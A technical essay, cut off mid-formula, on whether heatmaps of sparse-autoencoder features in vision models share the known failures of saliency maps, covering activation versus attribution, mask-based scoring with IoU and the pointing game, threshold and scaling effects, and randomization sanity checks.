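# Do Heatmaps of Sparse Features Inherit the Known Failures of Saliency Maps?

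## Saliency maps, sparse features and what a heatmap can claim

In the study of vision models, a heatmap is an image overlaid with colour to show where some quantity is large. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to the model's output. More recently, researchers have made heatmaps with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. The colour in these heatmaps shows where one chosen feature is active. They look much like saliency maps, which have known failures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some methods produced maps that barely changed after random weights replaced the model's learned ones. Whether heatmaps of sparse features share these failures depends on how people make them and what viewers take them to prove.

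### Looking right and being right about the model

The basic recipe for a saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their network took a photograph and returned a score for each of 1,000 classes. They wanted to rank the pixels of a given image I₀ by their influence on the score S_c of one class c. Had the score been a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would have settled the matter. A deep network's score is highly non-linear, so they replaced it with a weighted sum that matches it close to I₀:

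S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + a, where w is the derivative ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The magnitude of w at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes w for every pixel, and the map shows each pixel's largest magnitude across the colour channels.

This is an estimate, and it holds only for small changes. If the score has levelled off, its derivative at a pixel can be tiny even though removing that pixel would change the answer. Integrated gradients, a later method, is meant to fix this by adding up derivatives over scaled versions of the image, starting from a baseline that stands for "nothing there". Other methods average over noisy copies, or multiply the derivative by the pixel value. All of these methods estimate influence because the model does not store it anywhere.

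Simonyan and colleagues expected the influential pixels to coincide with the object, and they used the maps to locate objects. Without location labels in training, they reached a 46.4% error in the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The winner, which did use such labels, reached 29.9%. The result was decent, but it also encouraged people to treat a map that highlights the object as a good map, even though such a map can still be wrong about what the model did.

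Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should separate two properties of an explanation that they often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They were writing about language systems, but they also considered heatmaps, which they treat as claims that some parts of the input mattered more than others. In a thought experiment that shows how much the two properties can differ, a tool highlights random content words whenever a text model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who see the highlights will do better at their task, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any of its answers.

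They advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, since anyone who could judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also advise against testing with labels that people supply. If an image model recognises boats by the water around them, for example, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly against a hand-drawn outline of the boat.

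It is less clear what should replace human judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail in some cases, and called for judging whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and kind of input.

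### From patches to an answer

Most sparse-feature heatmaps show features of a vision transformer, and the way this network processes an image explains much of what can go wrong. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, in which the model cuts the image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" model), and the model adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is the patch token. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch.

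The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer they exchange information by attention. Every token produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and hands the token the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The layer adds the result to the token's existing vector, and a small network then processes each token separately. Each token can attend to any other, not just its neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that their attention layers are global from the first layer on.

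A token therefore keeps its place in the grid while taking in information from other parts of the image. After ten layers, the token over a bird's wing may carry information about the beak, the branch or the general look of the scene. People who build these systems know this. *ConvCue* (2026) describes each visual token as matching a location in the image while possibly holding context from beyond it, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a primer, describes tokens that capture both local detail and global structure. This is easy to forget when looking at a heatmap because it shows each token only at the square where it started.

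Vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text, differ in how image tokens affect their output. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and scores how well a picture and a caption match. In its transformer version, the final class token represents the whole picture. A patch token can affect the score only if a later attention layer carries some of its information into the class token.

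Chat-style VLMs, by contrast, usually combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open example whose projector is a single trained matrix. This matrix converts the grid of CLIP patch tokens into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these vectors in one sequence with the words of the question and draws information from them through its own attention layers.

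Some models merge image patches before passing them to the language model, so a heatmap on the encoder's grid can be much finer than the input the language model receives. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder of Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches, which the model then averages down to 256 tokens, so each token covers a 4 × 4 block of patches. The model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) also merges neighbouring patches before projecting them.

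### The sparse autoencoder and its activation map

The individual numbers in a patch token rarely mean anything on their own. One number may rise for several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is that a network packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to unpack them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to pull a large number of readable features out of a small language model, and vision researchers soon took over the method. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to patch tokens, the SAE takes a token's vector h at a chosen layer and computes

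z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The first line encodes. W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The vector z is much longer than h, but most of its entries should be zero. The second line tries to rebuild h from those few active entries. Training pushes down

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_k

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. (Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest entries.) Nobody labels anything in this process. If an entry of z ends up tracking blue feathers, it does so because that helped to rebuild tokens cheaply.

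Each entry z_k is one sparse feature. Row k of W_enc detects the feature, and column k of W_dec is the direction it adds to the rebuilt token. The dictionaries are big. PatchSAE, trained on the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers, expands 768 numbers into 49,152 features (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*).

Sparsity is also relative. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports about 500 or more active features per patch in a CLIP model, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small. Five hundred is only about 1% of the dictionary's 49,152 features, but anyone who publishes a single clean heatmap has still chosen it from hundreds available for the same patch.

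To make a heatmap of feature k, researchers run the image through the encoder up to the chosen layer, pass each patch token through the SAE, and place the resulting values of z_k on the image grid. The result is the feature's activation map, which for PatchSAE has 196 values in a 14 × 14 grid. Lim and colleagues display it by multiplying each patch of the photograph by its value, so that inactive regions go dark. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also encodes each patch token separately and shows the activation strengths as a heatmap.

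Maps made this way can be ragged, since the SAE treats each token without regard to its neighbours. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes features that break into scattered pieces to the training objective, and adds a term that penalises fragmentation. Wittenmayer and colleagues get smoother maps by blending the tokens of similar-looking regions before the SAE receives them. Both choices have a basis beyond appearance, since the *Independence Prior* paper shows that neighbouring tokens in a frozen vision transformer depend on each other. Even so, a tidy outline on such a map is partly a result of these design choices. In CFM's case, the map also describes the blended tokens, which differ from the ones CLIP produces by itself.

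An activation map, however ragged or smooth, differs in kind from a saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps approximate how a score would change if a pixel changed. An activation map shows values the SAE computed, without using a derivative, a baseline or a linear approximation of a non-linear function.

However, z_k comes from the SAE, which researchers attached to an existing vision model. The vision model computes h and does not use z_k. The SAE's copy ĥ is also imperfect, so when Stevens and colleagues edit a feature inside a model, they first record the error h − ĥ and add it back afterwards to preserve what the dictionary failed to capture.

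### Four claims in one picture

Stevens and colleagues discuss a photograph of a blue jay that a CLIP-based classifier identifies correctly. They select the patches on the bird's wing and find the strongest sparse feature there. The other images that activate it most strongly show blue feathers. Its activation map would show the wing lit up and the rest dark. A viewer could form any of four beliefs from that map, and most people will form all four at once.

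The location claim is that the feature is active at the tokens over the wing. This is true by construction, because the map plots the feature's activation at each token. It can be wrong only because of a bug or a misleading display, for instance if the software scales every map to full brightness and makes a weak activation look strong. Whether the highlighted squares match the outline a person would draw around the wing is a separate question that requires measurement. Nothing in a saliency map is true by construction in this way, because everything it shows is an estimate of influence. So the question of whether feature heatmaps inherit the failures of saliency maps concerns the other three beliefs, which a feature heatmap supports much less than its appearance suggests.

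The evidence claim is that the blue pixels of the wing made the feature active. The feature's location doesn't establish this, because attention moves information between tokens, and the value at a wing token might depend substantially on the crest or the whole silhouette. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports features that peak on one part of an image while their evidence lies in another. Finding the evidence requires an attribution map, which estimates how much each input patch contributed to a chosen number, here z_k. This is again an estimate of influence, so the lessons learned from saliency maps apply to it.

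The terms used in the literature make it easy to mistake where a feature activates for what caused it to activate. Lim and colleagues call PatchSAE's maps "spatial attribution" and write that they highlight the patches contributing to a concept, although the maps plot activation. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image generators, collects the patch at a feature's strongest token in each of many images and calls the collection the feature's "visual evidence". Both methods are reasonable ways to browse features, but neither tests what caused the activation.

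The concept claim generalizes from one picture to what a feature stands for, such as blue feathers. But a highlighted wing fits "blue", "wing", "feather texture" and "jay" as well as it fits "blue feathers". Researchers usually choose among such names by looking at the images that activate the feature most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) argues that this relies on correlated evidence, since whatever tends to appear alongside the real trigger will also appear in the top images. It proposes giving a VLM a blank white image, switching the feature on inside the vision encoder, and having the language model describe the result.

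An example from Stevens and colleagues shows how heatmaps can suggest a misleading name for a feature. In CLIP, they found a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and found a feature that was also active on the Brazilian pictures. Someone who saw only its heatmaps on those pictures could reasonably have called it a Brazil feature, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

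An auditor cares most about the last belief, the use claim, which is that the model answered "blue jay" because of this feature. Stevens and colleagues have evidence for this claim in the case of their bird. When they reduced the feature's value inside the model, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. They count this as an advantage over the saliency method Grad-CAM, which suggests a hypothesis about a prediction but provides no natural way to test it. The advantage is real, but it comes from the intervention, since the heatmap alone doesn't show whether the feature affected the prediction.

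Turning a feature up gives weaker evidence that a model relies on it than turning it down. In LLaVA, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets one feature to a chosen value at every image token and steers the answer towards that feature's concept, even when the image doesn't contain it. This shows that the language model can respond to the feature, but doesn't establish whether it relied on the feature for an ordinary, unedited photograph.

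An active feature does not always explain the model's answer. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) attached an SAE to the vision encoder of a LLaVA model and examined a few of its mistakes. Asked whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand, the model chose the surface, although features for knitted gloves were active and its attention fell on the hand. When they rephrased the question to mention a hand with a mitten, the model answered correctly. They suspect that the word "hand" connects poorly with the visual feature for gloves. In another case, the model was shown the illusion that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and it described a duck although rabbit features were also active. An activation map of a rabbit feature would have located the feature accurately in that image but would not have explained why the model wrote "duck". These are hand-picked cases from one model,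 so they don't show how often this happens.

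## Measuring where a feature fires

Before researchers began using sparse autoencoders to interpret vision models, they had two ways to measure how well an activation map matches something a person could outline, such as a wing or a rabbit. One compares the whole active region with the outline, and the other checks only the location of the peak. Both depend on choices about how to measure the match, which can change the score as much as the feature does.

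### Choosing tokens and drawing the region

The first choice is which tokens to apply the SAE to. Class tokens have no location in the image, so applying the SAE to them gives one number per feature for each image rather than a map. Each patch token has a location, but encoders differ in how closely the token's content reflects what is there.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured where features fire in a LLaVA-style model. They trained its projector so that an SAE made for the language model's text would also work on image tokens. For each photograph from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects, they took the three strongest features at every layer and kept those whose label named an object in the picture. They then checked whether each feature's most active token fell inside that object's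 box. It did so 93% of the time with DINOv2 as the encoder, 70% with I-JEPA, which was also trained without text, and only 20% with CLIP. In one picture, a cat feature peaks on a background token away from the cat. They attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image. Larger language models raised that score, but it stayed well below DINOv2's. A poor score may therefore come from the encoder even when the SAE is good.

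The next steps are to pick images that come with masks (the pixels that a person has labelled as belonging to some concept), set a threshold above which the feature counts as active, and enlarge the coarse grid of activations to the size of the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set the pattern. They studied convolutional networks, whose individual units also produce a grid of values for each image. For each unit k they found the level that only 0.5% of its values exceeded, over all positions in all images. They enlarged each grid by interpolation, kept the region M_k above that level, and compared it with the region L_c labelled with concept c. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

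IoU = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

The sums run over the images in the dataset. The IoU is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues computed it for every unit against 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and labelled each unit with the highest-scoring concept. They counted a unit as a detector for its concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

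*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this cut-off is surprisingly low and comes without an explanation. It is low partly because a unit that is active on 0.5% of the total area can't have an IoU above 0.1 with a concept that fills 5% of it, even if all of the unit's active area falls inside the concept. Bau and colleagues also report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked. That result makes 0.04 reasonable for comparing networks, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a particular unit detects lamps.

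Human raters checked the automatic labels. For units they could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels that other people had written. In another experiment, randomly rotating a layer's 256 values, which mixes the units together without losing any information, reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. So the score depends on which directions one reads out of a layer, and an SAE is a way of choosing new directions.

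The second measure, the pointing game, uses only the highest point on the map, not the extent of the region. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it to test maps that highlight a named category. The tester counts a hit if the highest point lands on an object of that category. Accuracy is the fraction of trials that are hits, averaged over categories. Some of the maps were only seven values across, so a peak within 15 pixels of the object also counted as a hit.

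The pointing game is easy when objects are large and central. Always pointing at the middle of the picture, the baseline, scored 69.5% on VOC07, a standard test set, and 27.7% on the more cluttered COCO. The best method in the paper scored 85.1% and 53.8%. But layer-wise relevance propagation, an established saliency method, scored 68.1% on VOC07 with one of the networks, slightly below the baseline. A hit rate means little without that comparison. The 20% that Kravets and colleagues found for CLIP is below the 27.7% baseline on COCO, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the tests selected objects differently, and one used boxes while the other used masks.

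### A worked example

Suppose an object covers four patches. A feature's activation is 10 on one of them, 8 on another, and 0 on the other two. Its activation is also 3 on each of two background patches, and 0 everywhere else.

| A patch counts as active at | Active patches | Of these, on the object | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | hit |
| 5 or more (half the maximum) | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | hit |
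| anything above 0 | 4 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | hit |

The feature and image are the same in every row, but the IoU doubles or halves depending on the threshold. The pointing game result stays the same because it depends on a single patch. It would not change even if the feature's activation were 9 on every background patch.

IoU also combines two errors, including background and missing part of the object. Precision (the share of the active region that lies on the object) and recall (the share of the object that is active) measure them separately. With the threshold at half the maximum activation, precision is 100% and recall is 50%, so the map misses half the object but includes no background. When any activation above zero counts, both are 50%, so lowering the threshold added only background.

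Enlarging the map to pixels adds another limit, because the outlines of real objects cut through patches. For example, a signpost 4 pixels wide might run down a column of 16-pixel patches, with a feature active on exactly the patches that contain part of it. If each patch stays square when enlarged, the active region covers four times the signpost's area. The IoU is then 0.25, and no threshold will improve it. Smooth interpolation changes the region's shape but can't recover detail finer than the grid. Low scores for thin or small objects are therefore partly due to patch size.

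### What thresholds and scaling hide

The threshold problem came up early in weakly supervised localization, where a network learns only from labels for whole images and must then locate the object. Researchers usually kept everything above 20% of each map's maximum. In the worked example, that rule includes the two background patches and gives 0.33.

In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue that any fixed threshold is misleading because the best one depends heavily on the data and the network. They retested class activation mapping, a method from 2016, against five successors that had reported large improvements. They gave every method the same small set of labelled boxes or masks for tuning and used scores that didn't depend on a fixed threshold. Averaged over three datasets, class activation mapping scored 64.5, and the five successors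 scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower. A baseline that placed a blob in the centre of every image scored 50.5. Much of the apparent progress over several years had come from tuning and thresholds.

For masks, they recommend computing precision and recall at every threshold and reporting the area under the resulting curve. For boxes, they report accuracy at the best threshold. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) objects to choosing the threshold this way, because it uses the correct boxes and so overstates how well a method would do without them. Someone scoring a sparse feature can avoid this by fixing the threshold on one set of images and measuring on another, or by reporting the whole curve.

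Scaling each map to its own peak causes a different problem, because it hides how strongly the feature fires. In a second image, the feature from the worked example might read 0.5 and 0.4 on the object and 0.15 on the two background patches, which is the same pattern at a twentieth of the strength. Divided by their own maxima, the two maps are identical, with the same colours and the same IoU of 0.5, so a viewer can't tell that the feature is barely active in one of them. Scaling can also make a strong activation look weak. If one background patch in the first image read 100, the 10 and the 8 would shrink to a tenth of the colour range or less, and the object would look dark although the feature's activation there hadn't changed. A single threshold for the whole dataset, as in *Network Dissection*, avoids both effects. So does a single colour scale for all the images, with each map's peak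 printed beside it.

One failure of this kind mostly does not carry over from saliency maps to heatmaps of sparse features. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes how a small region of very low values brightens the rest of a map when software also shifts the map so that its lowest value becomes zero. If the object has a value of 10, the background 0 and one patch −20, the background ends up at two thirds of full brightness. An SAE with a ReLU has no negative activations, and a sparse feature is exactly zero on most patches, so the lowest value is nearly always zero already.

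The choice of images can hide even more than the choice of colours. Most papers illustrate a feature with the few images that activate it most. Suppose a feature's activation is 9 or 10 on five photographs of French fries and 2 on four thousand photographs of other yellow things. The top five images would all show fries, and the heatmap might closely match a mask of the fries. Nearly all of the feature's activity would be on images the viewer never saw. Network Dissection has a milder form of this problem because it discards all but the top 0.5% of a unit's values.

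How the images are ranked also matters. If each image has 576 tokens, an image where the feature's activation is 1 on every token has a higher average than one where it is 100 on four tokens and 0 on the rest (1 against 0.69). Ranking by the average therefore favours images in which the concept fills the frame, where overlap with a mask is easiest to get.

### How papers on vision SAEs score features

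Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, applied mask-based scoring to sparse features in a chat-style VLM. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the 25th layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, they ranked about 46,700 images by average activation and kept the top five. They blacked out all but the most active patches and asked a larger VLM what the visible parts had in common. A small language model shortened the answer to a phrase such as "train tracks". A segmentation system then outlined whatever matched the phrase in the same images, and the score is the IoU between the outlined and active regions.

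Over a sample of 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Features for materials scored highest (0.39) and features for colours lowest (0.10). Zhang and colleagues note that an accurate description can still have a low score. For example, a feature for written words had an IoU of 0.10. Human judges accepted 75% of a sample of descriptions, and GPT-4o accepted 89%.

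Comparing 0.20 with 0.005 is a weak test because an overlap near zero is almost guaranteed on a random image, where a sparse feature is usually inactive and the thing it is named after is usually absent. The procedure also lacks an independent ground truth, since the phrase that defines the mask comes from the feature's own active patches in the same five images. A high score means that a VLM could describe the active region well enough for a segmentation system to find it again. That is useful to know, but it doesn't test the description on new images. The main text also omits the threshold above which a patch counts as active. In the worked example, changing that threshold alone moves the score from 0.33 to 0.5.

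Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made nearly the opposite choices. Their labels come from people, they use all the images, and they count any activation above zero. They ignore activation strength to penalise features that mean one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. A limitation is that they work with whole images. They score whether a feature is active in pictures that contain a striped belly, for example, but not where in the picture it is active.

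The monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* needs no labels at all. It measures how similar the images are that activate a feature. A separate vision model, DINOv2, gives each pair of images n and m a similarity s_nm. The activations of feature k, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, give each image a weight a, and the score is the weighted average

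MS_k = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

over all pairs of different images. Take three images with weights 1, 1 and 0.1. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, the score is 0.92/1.2, or about 0.77. Every image counts according to its activation, so nobody has to decide how many top images to look at. The paper gives this as its reason for the design, since features differ in how specialised they are and no fixed number would suit them all.

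The score agrees with human judgment reasonably well. In a study with 1,000 questions and 71 participants, people compared the images for two features and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, close to guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The study validates the score as a measure of how alike the images look. But it used no masks, and most of the SAEs in the paper took class tokens as input, so a high score doesn't show where a feature is active. Scores of this sort also may not track what an SAE has learned, because the existing metrics that Klotz and colleagues checked didn't reliably distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

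In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) returned to scoring individual patches. They adapted the autointerpretability score from language-model research, which rates a description by how well it predicts a feature's activations. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a VLM caption every cell. A language model read the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and proposed a concept. It then received only the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and predicted the activation in every cell. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Shuffling the captions lowered it from 0.35 to about zero.

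This design fixes two weaknesses of the mask-based pipeline by testing the description on new images and including some that the feature may not respond to. It also has a coarse spatial element. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 over 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect the captioner's shortcomings. To check the method against people, Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 participants do the same task for two features. Per-image scores for people and the model correlated at 0.62, but with only 14 usable images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

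They also computed six established metrics for the same 27 combinations. Their conclusion that these metrics correlate neither with one another nor with the new score is slightly too strong, because three pairs did correlate strongly. All three were among measures of sparsity and of the dictionary's geometry, and two correlated in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. The monosemanticity score and the autointerpretability score did not correlate with each other.

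The formula that Chiaburu and colleagues print for the monosemanticity score complicates that last result, because it divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the sum of the weights. In the three-image example, this gives 0.31 instead of 0.77. Adding 97 images on which the feature doesn't fire leaves the original score at 0.77 but lowers theirs to 0.0002. Their version therefore drops when a feature is rare, however similar its images are. This may be why their values lie between 0.0004 and 0.11, whereas they give the original paper's range as roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Until somebody repeats the comparison with the original formula, their result is weak evidence that the two ideas conflict. The scores still clearly measure different things, and a good result on one doesn't stand in for a good result on another.

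### What agreement with a mask supports

Agreement with a mask is evidence that a feature represents a concept. Objects vary in position, size and surroundings, so a feature that overlaps with the same kind of object across hundreds of images is unlikely to do so by chance. Masks can also help choose between names that fit a single image equally well. If a feature overlaps with wings of all colours but not with blue skies or blue cars, "wing" is a better name than "blue". Whole-image labels are much worse at this, because wings and blue feathers appear in many of the same photographs. Klotz and colleagues warn that a feature can match an image-level label because it responds to the background or to something that often accompanies the concept.

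Disagreement is harder to interpret, partly because SAEs often split a concept between several features, each of which covers part of the object. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* measured the effect of this splitting on photographs with a label for every region. For each class, it compared the accuracy of the single best feature with that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the same DINOv2 tokens. For one common type of SAE, the best features reached 57.5% of the probe's score. Adding a penalty on fragmentation raised this to 65.4%, though the SAE then reconstructed fine detail less accurately. Both SAEs used the same encoder and photographs, so the first SAE's lower score did not mean that the encoder lacked the concept. More simply, a score may be low because the labels don't include the right concept, as Bau and colleagues mention.

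The more serious problem is that the object may be the wrong thing to compare the map with, as in the earlier example of a model that recognises boats by the water around them. Choe and colleagues prove a version of this for maps that score each patch by how strongly it predicts the class. Suppose that half of a set of photographs show ducks, that water fills 40% of the patches in those and 2% in the rest, and that webbed feet fill 1% and 0.5%. A patch of water then comes from a duck photograph 95% of the time, and a patch of feet only 67% of the time. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold can make the map match the duck's outline, even though it correctly scores how well each patch predicts "duck". *Excitation Backprop* presents a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet as a typical failure, and explains that the two often appear together.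 If the network did recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was correct even though it counted as a miss in the pointing game.

Activation maps inherit this problem only if someone scores them against the object in the model's answer. A feature doesn't have to stand for that object, and its map doesn't show what influenced the answer. A fair test compares the map with the concept that someone says the feature stands for. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants recognised the two features, from an SAE trained on photographs of birds, as "branches" and "water". Both maps should score close to zero against outlines of the birds, but the water feature is still the first one to check if an auditor suspects that a model uses the lake to identify ducks.

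## Randomization tests of saliency maps

Agreement with a mask doesn't show that a heatmap depends on the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, also traces ducks and wings, and it uses neither a model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, looked much like an edge detector's output. They warned that a viewer can easily mistake highlighted edges for the reason behind a model's answer. They therefore tested the maps by damaging the model and checking whether the maps changed.

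### Random weights and shuffled labels

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace them. In the cascading version of this test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and recomputed the map. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomized single layers while keeping the rest as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. Besides Inception v3, they tested two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

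They compared the maps from before and after randomization in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels. One kept the signs of the scores (a negative score means that a pixel counts against the class), and the other used absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images window by window and is high when their values vary together. The fourth correlates the directions of edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared real saliency maps with random noise and got averages close to zero on all four.

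The plain gradient, the original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, passed. Grad-CAM also passed. It is a coarser method that weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that channel, sums the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. But Grad-CAM's result depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the failing methods' maps did.

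Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient with one change to how the signal travels back through each ReLU. If f is the ReLU's output and R is the signal arriving from the layer above, the signal that continues downwards is

ordinary gradient: R if f > 0, otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation: R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, which gives a crisp picture of the object. In the 2018 tests, that picture hardly changed however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this map by Grad-CAM's, failed in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

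These results probably overstate the failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when early layers were random. In their own run, the map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer. The last layer produces the class score, so this result alone disqualifies the map as an explanation of that score.

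With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map persisted when computed on absolute values. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signs, which indicate whether each part of the bird counted for or against the class, had therefore become arbitrary.

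In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained new networks until they predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. These networks had memorised their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient's maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input still showed the digit, with altered signs. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily believe that the network had learned the shapes of digits.

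### Why the outline survives

For gradient-times-input, the explanation is simple arithmetic. Take four pixels of an MNIST image, two from the black background and two from the digit, and compare the gradient of a trained network with random numbers:

| | Background | Background | Digit | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Trained gradient | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
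| Random gradient | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pixel × trained gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Pixel × random gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.24 |

Both products look like a bright digit on a black background when plotted as absolute values. The outline comes from the image, and the model affects only the signs and the shading.

Integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, measured as its difference from a baseline. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed this factor and repeated the cascading test on an Inception network. The maps then looked random from the third step onwards, and SSIM was roughly half its value with the factor. On a text classifier, both versions responded to randomization. Each word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its vector, so positive and negative terms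 tend to cancel and little of the input's structure survives. They recommend computing maps with and without the multiplier, which takes almost no extra computation.

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its outlines must come from somewhere else. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer of random filters. For a patch y of the image, the signal that returns from the score of class k is

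Σ v_ik w_i, summed over the filters with w_i · y > 0

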